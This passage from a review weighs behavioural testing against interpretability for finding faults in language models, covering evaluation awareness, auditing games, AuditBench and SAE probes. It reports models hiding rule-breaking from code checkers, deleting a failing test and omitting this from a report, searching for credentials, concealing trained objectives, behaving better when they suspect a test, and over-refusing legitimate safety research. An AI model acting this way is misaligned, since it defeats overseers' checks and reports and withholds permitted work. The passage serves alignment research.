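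In one scenario, a user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium on an illegal marketplace. The model refused and discussed the danger of nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a "safety evaluation context". Given its other evidence, Anthropic judged the overall rate of unspoken awareness low enough that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in extreme cases. Anthropic had not measured earlier models this way, so this figure can't be used to tell whether unspoken awareness was rising.

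Suppression had much the same effect on an early version of Mythos Preview as on Opus 4.6. Suppressing each of three vectors related to testing and monitoring moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. The average score for deception also rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.

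In another experiment on Mythos Preview, researchers steered a feature for unsafe and risky code while the model was searching a computer for passwords and other credentials. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, but so did amplifying it, because the model then treated the search as unsafe and refused. The effect of steering a feature therefore can't be reliably predicted from its label. The same may be true of features for fiction or testing, and random controls don't remove this uncertainty.

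The problem has persisted in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, although it behaved better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most measures of alignment.

### Unspoken reasoning about graders

A model may also reason about how its work will be scored. In training, the grader is usually a program or another model, and a model that works for the grader's approval may cut corners where it expects the grader to miss them. Anthropic found signs of such reasoning in Mythos Preview's activations when the model's written text contained none. Anthropic says this happened in a "small number" of training episodes and gives no rate.

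In the first of two published examples, the model had to complete a task without macros or scripts. It used macros anyway and added to its script an unused variable named to suggest that it had not used macros. NLA descriptions at that point included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

The second task was to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its final report. NLA descriptions at about 10% of the tokens referred to grading, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The instructions said most of the model's reward would come from fixing the failing tests, so some attention to grading is unsurprising.

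Anthropic did not test whether the unspoken reasoning caused either action. An SAE feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, which supported part of the account, but the researchers found no feature for graders. They still trust the NLA because grading came up so often, and they suspect their SAE was too small to learn a grader feature.

Both faults were also visible in the model's behavior. A program can check whether a script contains macros or a test file has disappeared. The NLA added a likely motive, which might help a developer predict where else the model would cheat. Anthropic doesn't report changing its training because of either episode.

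### Whether internal evidence has stopped a release

Anthropic's accounts of its decisions to release Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview don't describe halting or delaying a release because of something researchers saw inside a model. They also don't specify what result of a suppression experiment would have stopped a release. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the formal decision about which safeguards to apply depended on what the models could do, which Anthropic assessed with tests, outside experts and staff surveys.

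Internal evidence came closest to being a condition of release when Anthropic was preparing Mythos Preview for wide internal use. For the first time, Anthropic kept a new model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team looked for signs of dangerous misalignment. The team ran about a dozen kinds of checks, including automated audits with and without suppressing the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. It found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The first version became available internally on 24 February 2026.

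The wait was planned regardless of what the activations showed, so internal evidence did not cause it. The review also missed the most concerning behaviour, such as the search for credentials and the attempts to conceal rule-breaking. This behaviour emerged only when staff used the model for real work under monitoring. Anthropic says the review did not test long tasks thoroughly enough and that its 24-hour length encouraged a focus on obvious failures. Suppressing evaluation awareness can make a model treat a scenario as real, but it can't reveal behaviour that the scenario gives the model no chance to show.

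Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. The main reason was the model's ability to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic had established this ability by giving the model software to attack.

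## Behavioural testing compared with methods that look inside

Most decisions about language models, including the decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, rest on how the models behave in tests. Sceptics of interpretability doubt that looking inside a model adds enough to be worth the effort.

### What the sceptics claim

A strong version of the argument for behavioural testing is that a fault matters because of what a model does to someone, so it will eventually show up in the model's outputs. Engineers also judge every repair by outputs, including repairs that began with a probe or a feature. On this view, looking inside can only suggest hypotheses, which engineers can also get by reading transcripts, searching the training data or trying more prompts. Since a language model is too complex to predict from its parts, testing it in a situation is the most reliable way to learn what it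 will do there.

The argument is that behavioural evidence is enough to find faults, explain them and fix them. These are three separate claims, and one can be true without the others. A company can fix a fault it never explained by returning to an older version of the model, or understand a fault well and still be unable to fix it.

One objection to interpretability is practical. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older essay, says its author had never seen anyone in industry use GradCAM heatmaps. The essay acknowledges that this and similar remarks are based on feeling, and they no longer describe the whole field, since Google, Anthropic and Rakuten run probes in live services.

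In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a more developed case against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits. They doubt that anyone can compress the behaviour of a large model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph that a person could use. A summary that short would also leave out unusual cases, which is where safety problems often arise. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

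Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend studying one kind of internal evidence, patterns of activity across many neurons, and don't claim that behaviour is enough. They credit this approach with making models more honest and more resistant to attack. In May 2025 they judged the returns from interpretability to be "roughly nonexistent". Most of the internal tools that have reached live services since then are probes, which are closer to what they recommend than to what they reject.

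### Faults that developers fixed from behaviour

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update, described in its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was a repair that needed no evidence from inside the model. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

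Behavioural evidence was enough to fix this fault, but it revealed the fault late. OpenAI's standard tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and has since added one. A probe for sycophancy might have flagged the problem, but a team that thought to build one could also have written a behavioural test for it.

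OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It could restore the old model without knowing which change was responsible, but it would need to know that to keep the useful changes and drop the harmful one.

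Anthropic's work on unnecessary refusals is a more ordinary case. The UK AI Security Institute told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused some of the institute's requests for help with research. No Anthropic employee had reported being held up by such refusals, but the company reproduced them with a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research in a coding setting. The Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of these requests, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 14%.

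Anthropic's researchers noticed that small changes to a prompt's wording often avoided a refusal. They concluded that the model was reacting to habits of speech common in attempted misuse, such as justifying a request before anyone has asked for a reason. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for harmful requests were active while Opus 4.6 read a prompt it refused, which "supported this interpretation". The refusal rate had already fallen in Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't explain how it reduced the rate, and nothing in its account suggests that the features guided the change. The features served as assessment evidence for a diagnosis the researchers had already reached by rewording prompts.

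### What automated researchers chose to use

A larger test of repair from behaviour comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, develop training methods against ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

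closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here baseline is the score of the model before this training, and 1 is a perfect score. If the baseline is 0.5 and the trained model scores 0.6, the method has closed 0.2 of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these values over three to five benchmarks. Values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give a mean of about 0.25, and a single value of 0 makes the mean 0, so a method had to improve the model's score on every benchmark.

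For each of the ten faults, the top-scoring method reduced the fault and also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The agents were allowed to use a model's internals, and they often did. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 24% used activation steering. To defend against jailbreaks, they combined safety training with edits to the direction that controls refusal, which Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024.

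The winning method against sycophancy also used steering. It made a frozen copy of the model less sycophantic by pushing the copy's activations away from a sycophantic direction, then trained the model to imitate the copy's output probabilities. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for a method against sycophancy with some ingredients forbidden, to see which ones mattered.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
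|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public datasets | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any data, plus imitation of an unsteered copy | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement came from learning to imitate a copy, which requires only output probabilities. Chen and colleagues attribute the last 7.7 points mainly to steering, which 74% of the methods in the unrestricted search used. The size of steering's contribution is uncertain because the final row also allowed other techniques, such as reinforcement learning and preference optimisation, and each row describes a single search. The agents retained steering because it raised behavioural scores, and they didn't need it to diagnose the model's faults. These repairs are research demonstrations in which internal methods were only one part of the approach.

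In another experiment, the agents could only create training data. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the repaired model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on this same audit, which may have inflated the result. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a developer can substantially reduce known faults in a frontier model by changing its training data and observing its behaviour.

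The faults had to be known already, because the agent needed a benchmark to improve on. Chen and colleagues list rare and undiscovered faults as a weakness of their approach. They also rejected any method that made the models more likely to recognise a test, but they measured this by what the models wrote, so they would have missed any recognition the models did not write down.

### A game with a hidden objective

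None of these repairs had a comparison group, so they can't show what a team with different tools would have done. Auditing games are designed to answer that question. Researchers hide a fault in a model and compare how well investigators with different kinds of access find it.

In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a model that aimed for high scores from reward models, which score answers during training by predicting which ones people prefer. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

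Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much internal access alone helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data, which a team can search without reading the model's activations. In the original study, searching that data by meaning was also a good baseline for comparison with SAEs.

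Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so in 2025 Bricken and colleagues used AI agents instead. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, which included the invented documents, but not with one trained on other data. The SAE may have been mainly an elaborate way to search for those documents.

### The same model with and without its training data

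Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two advantages by varying them. Their investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. The agent could always talk to the model, and in different runs it could also use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), an SAE or a search of the training data. They trained the NLA and the SAE on general text that contained none of the invented documents. An investigation succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited recognised biases in reward models.

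| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining data only | No improvement, because searching already worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

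The first row is the best controlled evidence that reading activations can explain a fault when the training data is unavailable. In a typical successful run, the agent noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe, applied the NLA to the reply and read a description that mentioned known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

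The lower rows support the sceptics more. Agents did better with only the pretraining data than with all the data, because they expected the fault to come from post-training and searched there when they could. With only the pretraining data, they searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the invented study almost at once. A better search strategy might therefore have removed the NLA's advantage in the last row too.

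The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found in this experiment. The agents could find such habits through conversation alone, but the NLA helped them connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause.

Some features of the design favoured the NLA. The grading rules came from the earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause giving credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the old rules had undervalued it. Success also required showing what the model had learned, which is hard to establish from behaviour when the model has been trained to hide it. The NLA's two parts began as copies of the model under investigation, so they had already learned about the invented study, and the NLA's descriptions may partly reflect that learning. The results also depended on the choice of layer. Descriptions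 from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Internal methods have their largest measured advantage in an experiment by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Of these, 20 had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a love of cats from lists of numbers. The method compares each model with the version that existed before fine-tuning:

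1. Run both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and record the activations in the middle layer.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the texts:

δ_j = mean(h_tuned,j − h_original,j)

3. Convert δ_j into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model name the closest tokens.
4. Add a multiple of δ_j to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and read the answers.

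The differences revealed what a model had been fine-tuned on, even though the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the method produced words such as "culinary", and a steered answer began to read like a cake recipe. An agent built on GPT-5 then used these results to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the topic, while 4 or more required specific details.

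| Information available to the agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The comparison is reasonably fair to behavioural testing because the agent could compare both versions of the model on every prompt. The agent without internal access also received ordinary replies to the 20 questions the researchers used for steering. It did well on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly described their training, but poorly on most of the others.

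Minder and colleagues warn against reading too much into this success. Every document in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that topic even when reading unrelated text. The researchers tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along δ_j with the original model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, improved predictions on ordinary text. The trace is therefore probably a form of overfitting.

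Real post-training covers many topics, and Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind in models with ordinary chat training. Mixing ordinary web text into the narrow data also weakened the traces. One ordinary document for every ten narrow ones had a substantial effect, and with equal numbers the agents no longer reached an average grade above 2. Some of the models learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, so the traces may have weakened partly because there was less to find.

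Test models of this type may therefore be too easy for methods that look inside. Most auditing games use narrow fine-tunes because researchers need a fault whose cause they know. A method that finds a planted obsession with cakes might find nothing in a commercial model whose fault came from a few bad examples among millions. The result is more directly useful to someone who downloads a modified open model and wants to know what the last person to train it was trying to teach it.

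### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared many tools on the same 56 models. They made each model by training Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess to it, using a milder or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and strength of training against confession.

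The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold ordinary conversations with a model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool 16 times on each model.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
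| Writing the user's turn with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no conversation format. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. In the versions with automatic prompts, a second model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results to the agent.

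Internal tools helped in one setting. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than conversation alone.

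Results varied widely between cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws. Using only conversation, the agent found this in one of 16 runs. It found it in eight with SAE features and 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with either prefilling or text completion with automatic prompts. No tool for looking inside the model helped the agent find the behaviour that favoured Anthropic's researchers. When the agent instead had the model write the user's turn, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

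A tool could also produce good evidence that the agent failed to use. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers, the SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty misled the agent, because steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent wasted time investigating.

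AuditBench is the strongest evidence here for the sceptics' claim about finding faults. Its models are narrow fine-tunes, which should have favoured internal methods, yet text-only methods did better. But all five internal tools used fixed prompts or steering vectors, while the best text-only tools used a second model to design their inputs. Without that model, they did no better than conversation. The comparison therefore partly measures how much effort the researchers put into each tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time.

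The text-only tools also failed on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool of any kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some text-only tools also need more access than a customer has. For example, Anthropic's public interface for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't allow prefilling, so an outside auditor would need the company's cooperation for that method too.

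### Sparse autoencoders compared with ordinary probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two internal methods, SAEs and linear probes, for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts unlike those used for training. SAEs could plausibly do better on these unfamiliar prompts. If an SAE feature corresponds to a real concept such as "harmful request", a classifier built on it should keep working when the style of the prompts changes. An ordinary linear probe, which reads the raw activations, might learn something specific to the training examples.

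The ordinary probes did better than those that used SAE features, possibly because SAE features only approximate an activation and can lose some of its information. Smith and colleagues say the ordinary probes take little compute and are very effective. They announced that, because of this result and parallel work, they were giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being.

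This decision is evidence that a simple reading of activations is often enough, and that taking them apart into concepts adds little. The main exception among the deployed cases is Rakuten's filter for personal data, where SAE features did help. Sceptics often cite the decision, but it doesn't favour behavioural evidence over internal evidence, because the winning method was also internal and DeepMind went on to help put probes into Gemini.

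Other experiments support the narrower view. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried SAEs on tasks such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted SAEs to do better, and that the improvements disappeared each time they worked hard to find a strong baseline. Similarly, SHIFT used SAE features to remove gender cues from a classifier of biographies, but deleting gendered words from the text turned out to work well too.

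*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether SAEs could recover known features from artificial data built from those features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from features that mostly don't match the real ones, which is a reason to confirm a feature's label by another method before acting on it.

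### Which replies the experiments support

Defenders of interpretability answer first that behavioural tests can fail when a model recognises them. The auditing experiments provide almost no evidence on this point. Their models had learned to deny their hidden behaviours when asked, but still displayed them in tests. None had learned to behave well only when it suspected a test, the case that worries developers most. Anthropic's suppression experiments provide better evidence, because Claude models sometimes behaved worse after steering had reduced their awareness of being tested.

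A smaller episode shows how behaviour alone can mislead. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published safety experiment, although nobody had given it any. The final model no longer did this when given the same prompt, so a behavioural test would have recorded the fault as gone. But when Anthropic generated descriptions of the final model's activations during a harmless reply, the descriptions still mentioned Jones Foods and often referred to December 2024, the month when the experiment was published. The model had stopped mentioning the scenario but still associated the prompt with it. Anthropic reports no harm from this association, but it would matter to anyone who planned to reuse the scenario as a test.

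Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring to read a model's activations rather than ask it afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The question may prompt the model to put together clues that it had not connected earlier, and the reliability of the answer depends on the model's honesty. Both reasons are sensible, but neither auditing benchmark measured how much they matter in practice.

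The second common reply is that internal access can save resources or time. The experiment on narrow fine-tuning clearly supports this, since an agent with activation differences and no further prompts did better than one that could send 50. Outside auditing, the probes at Google and Anthropic are stronger evidence because they screen live traffic with a small fraction of the compute a language model would need. In AuditBench, however, every agent had the same token budget, and the internal tools mostly failed to produce more correct answers. The saving is therefore large when a developer already knows what to look for and has to check millions of messages, but unreliable when an investigator doesn't know what is wrong.

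Orgad and colleagues argue that standard tests detect failures but can't explain where they come from or suggest a principled fix. This is too strong as a general rule, because Anthropic's researchers explained the unnecessary refusals by rewording prompts, and agents with the right data explained the reward-model case with a text search. The NLA experiment supports the narrower claim that when nobody can search the training data or knows which part to search, reading activations can provide an explanation that conversation with the model doesn't.

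Orgad and colleagues also argue that testing alone can't establish what a model is ultimately trying to do, or rule out a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. They are right about testing, since no finite set of prompts covers every input. But the internal tools in AuditBench often missed hidden behaviours even when a model was displaying them, so a clean result from those tools would be weak evidence that nothing was hidden.

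David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, defends research driven by curiosity. On this view, basic research should not be judged by whether it already beats a practical baseline, because nobody can predict which findings will be useful. Orgad and colleagues cite Bau in accepting that foundational work may eventually lead to action. The history of model editing fits this argument, since researchers described feed-forward layers as memory before anyone built a method on that description.

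Auditing games and benchmarks measure how much current tools help an investigator, so they can't settle whether to keep studying models' internals. A poor score for SAEs in 2026 is a good reason not to build a safeguard on them now, but a much weaker reason to stop studying how models represent concepts. Practical comparisons can also help researchers understand models. As Orgad and colleagues point out, a finding that works in an application is more likely to describe the model itself rather than an artefact of the analysis. Researchers who tested SAEs against simple baselines learned something about the features as well as how useful they were.
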